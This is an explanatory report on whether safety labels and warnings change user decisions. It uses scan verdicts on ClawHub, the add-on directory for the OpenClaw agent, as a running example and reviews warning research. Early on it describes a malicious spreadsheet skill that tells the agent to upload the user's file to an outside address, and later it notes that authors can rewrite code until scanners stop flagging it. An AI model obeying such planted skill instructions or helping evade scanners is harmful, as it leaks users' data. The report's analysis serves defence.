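# Do simplified safety labels for AI systems change what users decide?

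## What a safety label is and how its effect is measured

A safety label is a short mark, grade or statement that summarises a product's safety to help people decide whether or how to use it. Examples include hazard symbols on cleaning products and hygiene grades in restaurant windows. People now also extend their AI systems with add-ons written by strangers, and some directories of these add-ons include safety labels.

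Suppose a user of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, wants it to summarise spreadsheets. ClawHub, the public directory of add-ons for OpenClaw, lists a suitable "skill". The listing shows a description, a download count, an install command and the result of a security scan, which is "clean". In OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation*, the guide to these marks in spring 2026, "clean" means "no blocking issue was found", which is weaker than a finding that the skill is safe. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a scan has to catch: a spreadsheet skill that does its job but, as a last step, directs the agent to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly for validation.

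The clean mark may help this user choose better, change nothing, or produce misplaced trust, which means relying on a product more than its safety warrants.

### Models, agents and agent components

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes the standard definition of an AI model as a mathematical construct that produces predictions or other inferences from input data. A simple chatbot puts an interface around a model and returns text. An AI agent can also run commands, edit files and send messages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by this ability to act directly on connected systems. In Agent Skills, an open format that Anthropic first developed, a skill is a folder with a file of written instructions and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. The agent at first loads only each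 skill's name and description, then reads and follows the full instructions when a task matches. Yang and colleagues point out that the agent follows them with its own privileges, so a skill can access whatever the agent can. A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as a mailbox search, and a tool server is a program that offers a set of tools over a standard connection. "Agent component" here means a skill, tool or tool server.

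### Kinds of label

A warning tells the user about a possible danger, either when they act or throughout use. One example is the hazard text on a bottle of drain cleaner. Another is the banner on some ClawHub pages, which says that ClawHub's security system flagged the skill as suspicious and advises the user to review the scan results first.

A seal has one level and appears only on products that passed a check. Blythe and Johnson (2018), in *Rapid evidence assessment on labelling schemes and implications for consumer IoT security*, describe a British example, Secured by Design, which accredits doors, locks and windows that meet a standard for resisting attack. An AI equivalent would be a "verified" badge that a directory gives only to skills that passed its scan.

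A tiered label has several ordered levels, like the A to G energy grades on European appliances. ClawHub's newer wording is also tiered. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists the results as Pass, Review, Warn and Malicious, and says that even a good result is no guarantee.

Authors use different terms for these labels. The US standards agency NIST recommended a seal for internet-connected household products in *Recommended Criteria for Cybersecurity Labeling for Consumer IoT Products* (2022), and calls it a binary label. Blythe and Johnson call tiered labels graded. They also discuss descriptive labels, which list facts such as how long the maker will supply updates and leave the judgment to the buyer.

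A seal doesn't distinguish a product that barely passed from one that passed easily. A missing seal is also hard to interpret, because the product may have failed the check or its maker may never have applied. For this reason, NIST wanted consumers to have access to a statement that labelled products are not necessarily more secure than unlabelled ones. Users can also mistake a tiered label for a seal. A skill could be labelled "clean", "suspicious" or "malicious", but a user who had seen only clean listings could easily have taken "clean" for a seal.

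Labels can differ in how they are displayed as well as in what they say. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008), Cranor places security messages on a scale from passive to active. Warnings at the active end stop users until they respond. Cranor's example is Firefox, which would not load a suspected phishing site (a fake site built to collect passwords) unless the user clicked a link to override the block. Users can ignore a passive warning, such as a browser icon that changes colour.

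OpenClaw's install command uses both interruptive and non-interruptive warnings. According to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, when the install policy on the user's system returns a warning, the program prints the reasons and waits for the user to type the skill's name before continuing. When ClawHub's own result is Review, the program prints a summary and a link and continues installing. It refuses to install malicious releases, and a refusal is not a label because the user has nothing to decide. Approval prompts, where the user allows or refuses one action an agent is about to take, are also interruptive, but they don't have to include a safety judgment.

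### From notice to a better action

For a label to do good, the user has to notice it, understand it, believe it and act on it, and the new action has to be better than the one it replaced. Most of this sequence comes from research on workplace warnings. In *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*, Conzola and Wogalter (2001) trace a warning from its source to a receiver, who must switch attention to it and keep it there. The next stages are comprehension, beliefs and attitudes, motivation, and compliance, and processing can stop at any stage. Cranor adapted the model to computer security and added that a message can also fail because the user is unable to do what it requires or because an attacker forges or hides it.

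A passive mark on a skill listing competes for the user's attention with the install command, the star count and the job the user came to do. Users also pay less attention to the mark as they see it repeatedly, an effect called habituation.

A user can notice a safety label, read every word and still misunderstand it. ClawHub shows a risk level of Low, Medium or High beside the audit status. OpenClaw defines this level as the amount of power a skill appears to have when someone uses it as intended, so a skill that publishes posts from the user's account may show Medium risk with no suspicion of malice. A user would therefore be wrong to take "Low" to mean that a skill is honest.

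Users are less likely to believe a warning when the evidence on the page conflicts. In April 2026, the listing for ClawHub's *skill-installer* showed "Suspicious" from one scanner directly above "Benign" from another. A user may also believe a warning but still go ahead because the work is due and no other skill does the job.

Losses compound at each step. If 60 of 100 users notice a warning, 70 percent of those understand it, 80 percent of those believe it, and half of those act on it, about 17 of the 100 change what they do (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.168). A redesign that made everybody notice the warning would raise the figure only to 28. Cranor cautions that people skip and repeat steps, so this calculation is much simpler than real behavior.

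The C-HIP model ends at compliance, which is reasonable when the hazard is certain, as with a wet floor. A label based on an imperfect check must also leave users who comply with it better off. This depends partly on label validity (how well the label tracks the product's actual safety) and partly on what users do instead. A user who heeds a warning on ClawHub may install a similar skill from a source that nobody has scanned.

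The energy label for refrigerators shows how a label can succeed at every step but the last. Blythe and Johnson explain that the grade came from an index, calculated by dividing the appliance's yearly consumption by a standard value for its type and volume, then multiplying by 100. Lower was better, and from July 2014 the boundary between A+ and A was 42. In an invented example, a large refrigerator uses 300 kilowatt-hours a year against a standard value of 750, and a small one uses 200 against a standard value of 400. Their indices are 40 and 50, so the large one gets the better grade. A buyer who wants a lower electricity bill notices the grade, correctly reads it as a measure of efficiency, believes it and buys the large refrigerator, which uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year more than the small one.

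### What studies measure

Studies of labels measure outcomes at different points along this sequence, and a headline that a label "works" may refer to any of them.

| Outcome | Usual measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Eye tracking, or recall of the label afterwards | Whether people understood it |
| Comprehension | Questions with a right answer | Whether they believe it or care |
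| Trust rating | Agreement on a scale, often 1 to 7 | Whether the trust fits the product, and whether any decision turns on it |
| Stated intention | "Would you install this?" | What people do when their own time, money or data is at stake |
| Observed choice | Recorded purchases, installs or click-throughs | Whether the choice was a better one |
| Harm avoided | Thefts, infections, illness, money lost | Which part of the label or its setting made the difference |

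Trust ratings need the most care to interpret, because a researcher cannot tell whether a rise in trust is a good result without knowing how safe the product was. A label that raises trust in a safe product may be working as intended, but the same rise is misplaced if the product is unsafe.

Stated intentions are easy to collect but tend to overstate a label's effect, because the question itself draws attention to safety and respondents can say yes without consequence. NIST warns that consumers' purchase intentions may differ from their behaviour, and recommends further testing after a labelling programme has started. Blythe and Johnson call this mismatch by its established name, the intention-behaviour gap.

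Observed choices avoid that problem but still need interpreting. The click-through rate is the share of displayed warnings that users click past. If most of the warnings were false alarms, many of those users were right to continue, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean the warnings failed.

Harm is the outcome that matters, and it is the hardest to study because it is rare. If one install in 1,000 ends in a theft, a study of 500 installs will more likely than not record no thefts, with or without a label.

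### Study designs and the size of an effect

In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly choose who sees the label, so the label is the only systematic difference between the two groups. If the groups' outcomes differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute that difference to the label.

Usage records are logs of what people did with a real product. The decisions have real consequences, and the samples are often very large. But unless the company varied the label at random, the people who saw it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

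In a hypothetical choice experiment, participants choose repeatedly between described products that differ in price, features and label, and researchers estimate how much each attribute influenced their choices. Participants don't pay for or install anything, so the result is a stated outcome, even when the statistical analysis is sophisticated.

An audit tests the label without involving users. Auditors run the check behind the label on products whose safety they have established separately, then compute its sensitivity (the share of unsafe products it flags) and its specificity (the share of safe products it leaves unflagged). Without that separate evidence, they can't tell whether the check is right. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) treats ClawHub's verdicts as a "silver" standard because they came from an automated review and no human adjudicated them. Comparing another scanner with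 those verdicts measures how far the two programs agree, and both may be wrong about the same skill.

Studies report the size of an effect in two main ways. For ratings the common measure is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individuals spread around their group's average:

d = (average with label − average without label) / standard deviation

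If people who saw a label rate their trust at 4.6 out of 7 on average, people who did not see it average 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then d = 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. The psychologist Jacob Cohen, who devised the measure, suggested treating 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. At d = 0.4 the two groups still overlap heavily. If the ratings are bell-shaped, a random person from the labelled group would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the label had no effect. Because d has no unit, researchers can use it to compare studies that used different scales, but a d calculated from trust ratings does not show whether anyone chose differently.

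A label's effect on choices is clearer as a percentage-point difference than as a relative change. If a warning lowers the share of users who install a flagged skill from 40 to 30 percent, the share falls by 10 percentage points, which is 25 percent of its original value. Reporting only the 25 percent figure makes the warning look more effective.

Neither figure measures how much harm the warning prevented. A fall of 10 percentage points over 1,000 decisions means 100 fewer installs. If 5 in every 100 flagged skills are malicious, and users cannot tell which, the warning has prevented about 5 malicious installs and about 95 harmless ones.

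## What theory predicts about labels and warnings

A label changes a decision only if it moves the user's estimate of the risk across the point where they would act differently. Suppose a skill would save its user $50 worth of work, but a malicious one would also cost them $1,000. Installing it pays on average as long as the chance that it is malicious is below 50/1,000, or 5 percent. A label that lowers the user's estimate from 10 percent to 4 percent would therefore lead them to install the skill, but one that lowers it from 4 percent to 1 percent would not change their decision, even if it is accurate.

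### How much a pass lowers the risk

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the probability that a product is unsafe even though it passed a check. The calculation uses the check's sensitivity, its specificity and the base rate, which is the share of all products that are unsafe.

chance unsafe after a pass = base rate × (1 − sensitivity) / [base rate × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × specificity]

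The numerator is the share of products that are unsafe and pass anyway. The denominator is the share that pass, safe or not.

If 10 of 100 products are unsafe, a check with a sensitivity of 60 percent and a specificity of 90 percent will flag 6 of the unsafe products and 9 of the safe ones, so 40 percent of flagged products are unsafe. Of the 85 products that pass, 4 are unsafe, or 4.7 percent. The effect on behaviour depends on how much risk each user will accept.

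| Highest risk the user accepts | No label (10%) | After a pass (4.7%) | After a flag (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| 5% | Refuses | Installs | Refuses |
| 20% | Installs | Installs | Refuses |
| 50% | Installs | Installs | Installs |

The label makes no difference to the most cautious and the most tolerant users. It leads a user with a 5 percent limit to install more and a user with a 20 percent limit to install less. A study that counted only total installs could therefore find almost no change, even if the label improved many individual decisions.

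The base rate of unsafe products matters as much as the quality of the check. In a directory where 1 percent of products are unsafe, a product that passes the same check still has about a 0.4 percent chance of being unsafe. Where 40 percent are unsafe, that chance is 23 percent. Both directories show the same "pass" label, and few users know the base rate in either.

### When a label makes users less careful

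Many users also check products themselves, such as by reading a skill's instructions or looking up its author. Suppose a user's own check misses 3 of the 10 unsafe products and the label misses 4. If the user rejects anything that either check flags, and the two checks miss products independently, 1.2 unsafe products get through on average (10 × 0.3 × 0.4).

Now suppose the label makes the user relax, and their own check starts to miss 8 of the 10. Then 3.2 get through (10 × 0.8 × 0.4), which is worse than the 3 that got through with no label at all. In general, harm rises when

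label's miss rate × user's relaxed miss rate > user's original miss rate

In this example, the label does harm only if the user becomes much more careless, with a relaxed miss rate above 75 percent (0.3 / 0.4). If the label missed only 2 of the 10, even a user who stopped checking altogether would be safer than before. A label can backfire this way only if it misses more than the user did alone, so careful users have the most to lose. An expert who used to miss 1 in 10 is worse off with this label once their relaxed miss rate exceeds 1 in 4.

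Assuming that the label's misses are independent of the user's favors the label, because an attack subtle enough to fool a human reader may also fool an automated scanner. If the label's 4 misses include all 3 of the user's, the label catches nothing the user would have missed, and a user who relaxes enough to miss the fourth product as well is worse off than with no label.

The condition also counts only unsafe products and leaves out the user's time. Someone who lets through 0.2 more unsafe products but saves ten minutes of checking on each of 100 may have made a sensible trade, provided they know they are making it. The theory doesn't predict how much people actually relax their checking, so experiments have to measure that.

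### False alarms and the cost of heeding warnings

The same arithmetic can make it reasonable to ignore a warning. Suppose 1 in 1,000 downloads is malicious, and a scanner flags 90 percent of the malicious ones and 5 percent of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 downloads, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 4,995. Fewer than 2 percent of its warnings are correct, so the user with a 5 percent limit is better off clicking through. Flagging every malicious download would barely change this. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would make about 8 percent of the warnings correct, which is above that user's limit, so the user should stop when warned.

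Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, used this kind of reasoning to defend people who ignore security advice. Security experts often called such users lazy. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that they were rejecting a bad bargain, because following the advice is worthwhile only if

cost of following it < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Herley's main example was phishing. Using an estimate that 0.37 percent of users fell victim each year, and assuming that each victim lost 10 hours sorting out the consequences, he put the expected loss at 2.2 minutes per user per year. A user who spent one minute a day inspecting web addresses would spend 365 minutes a year, which is 164 times the expected loss, even if the inspection worked perfectly.

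Herley was even more critical of certificate warnings, which browsers show when they can't verify a website's identity. He knew of no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm. Phishing sites hardly ever used certificates, so they didn't trigger the warnings, and nearly all warnings came from legitimate sites with expired or misconfigured certificates. But Herley also observed that attackers went without certificates because they didn't want to risk the warning. The warnings may therefore deter some attacks, a benefit that isn't captured by counting true and false alarms.

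One reply to Herley is that rare losses may be very large. If a victim lost the equivalent of 1,000 hours instead of 10, which is conceivable for a small business whose customer records leak, the same 0.37 percent risk would justify about 36 seconds of care a day. An average also understates the danger to someone who couldn't recover from the loss. This is why people buy fire insurance even though the premiums exceed the average payout.

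Losses may also fall on others. Herley noted that banks reimbursed most victims of online fraud, which helps explain why users took little care, but the banks still bore the loss. A user who bears a tenth of the harm has reason to take only a tenth of the care that would be worthwhile for everyone together. This objection doesn't defeat Herley's argument about phishing, because he estimated total direct losses in the United States at $60 million a year, far less than the $15.9 billion at which he valued a daily minute of every online adult's time. The objection is stronger for an employee whose AI agent can access customers' data, since the employee saves the time and the customers bear most of the loss.

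Herley wanted fewer warnings rather than none, aimed at the people at risk and in proportion to how often the harm occurs. An accurate warning that appears twice a year can easily pass his test, even though daily vigilance against the same threat fails it.

### Hidden quality and the case for disclosure

Labels also affect sellers. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), the classic account of a market where buyers can't judge quality, takes used cars as its example ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). In Akerlof's model, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every sale would benefit both sides. But only the owner knows a car's quality.

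At a price of 1, owners offer only cars with a quality of 1 or less. Their average quality is 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer. If the price falls to 0.75, owners withdraw the cars with a quality above 0.75, the average drops to 0.375, and buyers will pay only 0.56. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to buyers than the price, so nobody trades.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), which argues for independent certification, applies this model to AI companies. A company that pays for safety teams and adversarial testing can't charge more for its product if buyers discount every company's safety claims equally. The paper cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73 percent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14 percent rated their own ability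 to assess AI risk as good.

Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licences as remedies. A brand works partly because disappointed customers can stop buying, but only if they notice the defect. The owner of a bad car soon does. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested the lemons model in a simulated market of AI systems. In *When Life Gives You AI*, they point out that users often can't verify an AI system's quality even after using it. A skill that does its job while copying the user's files may never lose a customer, so the case for an outside check is stronger for AI systems than for cars.

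Another theory, which economists call unraveling, predicts that good sellers will disclose their quality voluntarily. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews this theory. Suppose four companies sell similar AI tools, and a buyer who knew how safe each tool was would pay $90, $70, $50 and $30 for them. If all four companies stay silent, buyers pay the average, $60. The best company gains by proving its quality and charging $90. The average of the remaining three is now $50, so the $70 company discloses too, and then the $50 company does the same. Buyers correctly infer that the only silent company is the worst one, so in theory labels don't have to be compulsory.

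This no longer holds if disclosure is expensive. Suppose it costs each company $15. The $90 and $70 companies still disclose, but the $50 company would keep only $35 if it disclosed, and it can get $40 by staying silent alongside the $30 company. Buyers then can't tell whether a silent company's product is mediocre or bad. Legal and competitive risks can also discourage disclosure. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a company that documents its system's limitations gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a guide to its weaknesses, a risk it could avoid by saying little.

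Unraveling also requires claims that buyers can verify. If a careless developer can write "security reviewed" on a listing as easily as a careful one, buyers can't use the phrase to tell them apart.

Finally, buyers have to notice when a seller discloses nothing and treat that silence with suspicion. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game where one player could share information with another or withhold it. Players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Someone who installs a few skills a year, and rarely learns which were harmful, gets very little feedback.

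Compulsory labels would stop developers from staying silent, but a developer who had to publish every security test might run fewer. Dranove and Jin give the similar example of a drug company that might study side effects less if it had to publish everything it found.

### Who applies for a seal, and how sellers game a grade

A voluntary seal can attract untrustworthy sellers. An established company gains little from a seal because its customers already trust it, but an unknown seller with something to hide may gain a great deal. If the check is lax, the seal costs that seller no more than it costs an honest one.

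Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, used Bayes' rule to show that a seal is informative only if trustworthy sites receive it more often than untrustworthy ones. For example, a market might have 900 safe products and 100 unsafe ones, with 5 percent of the safe sellers and 20 percent of the unsafe sellers applying for a seal. If the certifier approves everyone, 20 of the 65 products with seals are unsafe (31 percent), against 80 of the 935 without (9 percent), so a user would be safer choosing a product without a seal. Even if the certifier rejected 60 percent of the unsafe applicants, 15 percent of the products with seals would be unsafe, against 10 percent of the rest. The certifier has to reject more than three-quarters of the unsafe applicants before products with seals are more likely to be safe than those without. Edelman's data on website seals showed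 that this kind of adverse selection also occurs in practice.

Users should eventually learn to ignore such a seal, and then sellers would have no reason to pay for it. Edelman offers two explanations for why bad seals survive. Some users are naive and never learn. Others learn slowly, from the quality of the sites certified in earlier years, so a certifier that starts with reputable members can keep users' trust while it admits worse ones.

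The certifier's income can make this worse. If sellers pay for the seal, strict standards drive away the certifier's customers. Dranove and Jin describe the same conflict among bond-rating agencies, which charge the issuers they rate. Even if every certifier is honest, sellers can produce a misleading label by trying several and publishing only a favourable result. If an unsafe skill has a 40 percent chance of passing each of three independent scanners, its author has a 78 percent chance (1 − 0.6³) of getting at least one pass to publish.

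Sellers don't necessarily want accurate certification. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025) reports an experiment in which competing sellers made higher profits when certification was noisy than when it was accurate, even before subtracting what they spent on certificates. Industry support for a seal is therefore weak evidence that the seal is valid.

Tiered labels create a different incentive because the reward jumps at each boundary. If a safety score of 80 earns an A and 60 earns a B, a developer at 79 has a strong reason to gain one more point, but a developer at 65 has no reason to improve to 75, even though that would increase safety much more. The developer at 79 will look for the easiest way to gain the point, which may not make the product any safer. Under the refrigerator index, for example, a manufacturer just short of a better grade could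 reach it by making the appliance bigger, as long as the standard value for its volume rose faster than its consumption.

Publishing the exact score would remove the jumps, but sellers could still game whatever the score measures. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work in which sellers who must disclose one aspect of quality invest in that aspect and cut back on others. They also cite evidence that hospital report cards led providers to avoid the sickest patients. Similarly, a skill's author could rewrite the code until the scanner no longer flags it, while leaving the harmful behaviour in place.

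### Simple labels and limited attention

The case for simple labels is that people have little attention to spare. If 2 percent of users read a ten-page security report and 60 percent notice a grade, the grade can improve more decisions even though it contains far less information. Erlei and colleagues make a similar argument about AI systems and recommend designing disclosures to help users act rather than to be complete.

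Users have different risk limits, as the table above shows, but whoever sets the pass mark for a seal chooses one acceptable level of risk for everybody. If a system that passes still carries a 4.7 percent risk, the seal suits a user who will accept 5 percent, but a hospital administrator who will accept only 1 percent needs the details that the seal leaves out. A short label with a link to the full findings can serve both, if the administrator follows the link.

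The best-known sceptics, law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), examined laws that require one party to give another standard information before a decision, such as loan terms or the risks of surgery. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, they concluded that these laws regularly fail because they depend on a long series of unlikely achievements: lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it properly, and people have to read it, understand it and use it well.

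In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), Ben-Shahar and Schneider reject simplification as a remedy, writing that decades of attempts have produced little progress. They distinguish overload, which is too much information within one disclosure, from accumulation, which is too many disclosures. Shortening a form helps only with overload. They give the example of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which designed mortgage forms that did well in laboratory tests. Borrowers receive at least 50 forms when they complete a mortgage, and the bureau's is only one of them. They compare people's attention to a common pasture, because each lawmaker who adds a disclosure uses up a little more of it and none of them considers the total.

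*Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, replies that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach and ignore many situations in which disclosure does seem to work. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument also applies less directly to safety labels than to loan documents, because a grade gives the user a judgment instead of raw facts. They accept that intermediaries who digest complex information can be useful when they are reliable, and a directory that inspects and grades skills is such an intermediary.

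The accumulation problem is harder to answer, because a new badge on a skill listing competes for attention with all the marks already there. A laboratory test that shows participants only the badge will miss that competition, as the tests of the mortgage form did. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also warn that disclosure can drive out better regulation. A directory with strong evidence that a skill is malicious can remove it instead of labeling it, which protects users who would never have noticed a label.

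## Laboratory experiments on attention to security warnings

Much of what researchers know about attention to safety labels comes from studies of web browsers, which warn people about fake or insecure sites while they are trying to do something else. In the first experiments, these warnings seemed almost useless.

### Missing signs and ignored warnings

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked 67 customers of one bank to look up account details online, such as the date of the last statement. Participants had to log in several times, and the researchers gave them increasingly obvious signs that something was wrong. First they removed the padlock icon and the "https" in the address bar, which indicate an encrypted connection to a verified site. Each customer had also chosen a picture, which the bank told customers to look for before typing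 a password. The researchers next replaced this picture with a notice that the bank was upgrading the feature. Finally, they replaced the login page with a full-page Internet Explorer 7 warning against continuing.

All 63 participants whose responses the researchers could confirm entered a password when the padlock was missing. When the picture was missing, 58 of 60 entered one, and 30 of 57 did so after seeing the warning page. Some participants were playing a role with a test account, but those who used their own accounts also took risks. Of these, 23 of 25 logged in without their picture, and 8 of 22 logged in after the warning.

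Like seals, the padlock and the picture protect users only if users notice when they are missing. Hardly any participants noticed, which fits the evidence that people aren't suspicious enough when information is missing. The picture may even have done harm. One participant said he ignored the browser's warning because he then saw the right picture, but an attacker who relays pages from the real bank can display the picture too.

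The warning page stopped many more participants than the missing signs did, but the experiment can't isolate how much of that difference was due to the page itself. Every participant saw the signs in the same order, so those who stopped at the warning page may have been reacting partly to the earlier signs. Internet Explorer 7 was also not yet in general use, so few participants had seen its warning before.

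Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, compared interruptive and passive warnings more directly. They told 60 people that the study was about online shopping, and had them buy paper clips from Amazon and a cheap electronic item from eBay with their own credit cards. After each purchase, the researchers sent them a fake email from the shop that linked to a fake login page. On these pages, Firefox users saw an interruptive warning, some Internet Explorer users saw an interruptive warning and others a passive one, and a control group saw no warning.

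| Warning | Participants | Recognised the warning from before | Understood its meaning | Entered details on a fake site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, interruptive | 20 | 4 | 17 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, interruptive | 20 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| None | 10 | n/a | n/a | 9 |

The passive warning made no detectable difference. It could take five seconds to appear, and if the user was already typing, the next keystroke closed it. Six of the ten participants missed it at least once, and two never saw it. This result is strong evidence against that warning but weaker evidence against passive warnings in general, because a mark that stayed on the screen would give users longer to notice it.

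Interrupting people helped, but nearly half of those assigned to Internet Explorer's interruptive warning still gave their details away. Some had read the warning and drawn the wrong conclusion. One reasoned that the danger couldn't be serious if the browser still offered a way to continue. Egelman and colleagues assigned people to the browser they already used, so Firefox's perfect result may partly reflect who chose Firefox, although the groups did not differ significantly in age, gender or reported internet use.

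The usual sequence from notice to action overstates how much users need to understand a warning to be protected by it. Two Internet Explorer users repeatedly closed the warning without reading it and clicked the link in the email again. After four or five attempts, they decided that the site was broken. They never learned that the site was fake, but they were safe because the easiest response to the warning was also the secure one. About a third of the participants who heeded a warning still believed that the email was genuine and that the shop would now cancel their order.

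In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) studied certificate warnings, which Herley thought had never saved anyone. They tested the warnings of three browsers and two redesigned ones on 100 people in a laboratory. One redesign first asked users what kind of website they were trying to reach, so that the browser could show its strongest warning only for sites such as banks. The redesigned warnings did better than the existing ones, but too many people still clicked through each warning. Sunshine and colleagues concluded that browsers should show fewer certificate warnings, by blocking unsafe connections and showing no warning in harmless cases.

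Even the modest gain from better design is uncertain. According to *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), a later comparison of certificate warnings by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues (2011) found no significant difference between designs, and participants mostly ignored all of them.

### How habituation develops

Many of these researchers blamed habituation, but they inferred it from what participants did or said afterwards. Others tried to observe it directly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates activity in different parts of the brain from changes in blood oxygen.

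According to the theory behind this work, the brain forms a model of something the first time a person sees it, then unconsciously compares later sightings with that model. If they match, the brain responds less and relies on memory instead. Brain scans show less activity when an image is repeated, and people look at fewer points on a familiar image. A user can therefore stop examining a warning without deciding to ignore it.

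*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time participants saw a warning, and fell further after that.

Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes, because a single session can't show whether attention returns after a rest. Each day, participants saw 260 images for three seconds each. Of these, 160 were warnings (40 different ones, each shown four times). Participants rated how serious each warning was, which kept them looking. The researchers also included pictures of ordinary software, some of them new each day. If participants had merely been getting tired, their response to the new pictures would have fallen too.

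Attention declined within each day and across the week. Participants fixed their eyes on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight. Vance and colleagues' estimates imply that participants lost about 0.76 fixations between the first and fourth showing of a warning on the same day and regained about 0.37, roughly half, by the next morning. The brain scans also showed recovery on the second, third and fourth days, but no significant recovery on the fifth.

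A user who looks less at a warning may still obey it, because they may recognise it at a glance and already know to stop. Vance and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, which ran for three weeks on students' own Android phones. Each weekday, participants installed and ranked three apps from a store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be able to do. The researchers told participants to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting photos or recording audio at any time, and made them pass a quiz on the four permissions.

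The 102 participants who completed at least seven days saw an average of 4.7 warnings per weekday. Those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 87 percent of dangerous apps at the start but only 55 percent at the end. In a survey after the experiment, participants in both groups still recognized the danger, rating their concern about the four dangerous permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, compared with 2 for the harmless ones.

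A break from warnings helped here too. Participants' odds of rejecting a dangerous app were about 2.2 times as high when they had not seen a warning for at least a day. Showing fewer warnings should therefore make each one more effective, as well as saving time.

### When harmless messages weaken serious ones

If the brain compares each warning with a remembered model, seeing a harmless message that looks like a serious warning could make people less attentive to the serious one. Psychologists call this carry-over generalization.

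Half of the people assigned to Internet Explorer's interruptive warning said they had seen it before. Egelman and colleagues think many of them were remembering a different message, because the browser used a similar design for sites with expired certificates. One participant who ignored the warning said it looked like ones at work "which I know to ignore". Across the experiment, people who recognised a warning were less likely to read all of it and more likely to ignore it. Firefox's warning looked different from the browser's routine messages, and only 4 of 20 users recognised it.

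Other differences between the browsers could explain this correlation, but two further experiments suggest the same effect. Vance and colleagues report that participants in *Crying Wolf* remembered how they had responded to earlier warnings and responded the same way to new ones, even when the risk or situation had changed. Egelman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had learned to dismiss one Windows message without reading it also dismissed a similar message in a different situation. They paid attention again only when the message had a more alarming design.

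Everyday exposure to warnings may have the same effect, although the evidence is people's own explanations. In an experiment by Krol and colleagues (2012), which Vance and colleagues also review, 81 percent of participants ignored a warning about a download. More than half of them later said they had ignored it because they saw warnings every day.

Carry-over can come from inattention or from experience. One of Egelman's participants said the warning had been a false alarm every time it had appeared before. That person had paid attention and was right about the earlier warnings, but wrongly applied that experience to a more serious one. A distinctive design could help with both problems by attracting users' attention and showing them that their past experience doesn't apply. This is a reason for a directory of agent skills to make a warning about likely malware look nothing like a routine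 notice that a skill needs internet access.

### Designs meant to hold attention

If the theory is right that people stop looking at a warning because it matches their memory of it, changing the warning's appearance should slow the decline. In the five-day scanning study, half of the warnings were "polymorphic", meaning that they varied between four versions, with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The number of eye fixations fell about a third more slowly within a day for these warnings than for unchanging ones, and about a fifth more slowly over the week. Variation didn't increase overnight recovery.

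The three-week phone experiment included a second group, whose warnings changed each time. Vance and colleagues made 16 versions, half of them animated, and gave each participant a new set of four every four days. At the end, this group rejected 76 percent of dangerous apps, compared with 55 percent in the group with unchanging warnings. The benefit lasted for the whole experiment, but the group's rejection rate still fell by 11 percentage points, and three weeks is too short to show whether people eventually get used to the variation itself.

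Another possible explanation for the decline is that participants concluded the warnings were empty, because nothing bad happened when they installed a dangerous app. Vance and colleagues reply that the apps were equally harmless for both groups, yet the group with changing warnings kept rejecting most of them. This comparison is good evidence that appearance matters, but both groups may also have learned from experience that the warnings were false, which could account for some or all of the 11-point fall.

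A simpler variation may also work. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007) randomised the position of the buttons in a security warning so that users couldn't click from habit. Vance and colleagues report that, in risky situations, participants ignored this warning less often than a conventional one.

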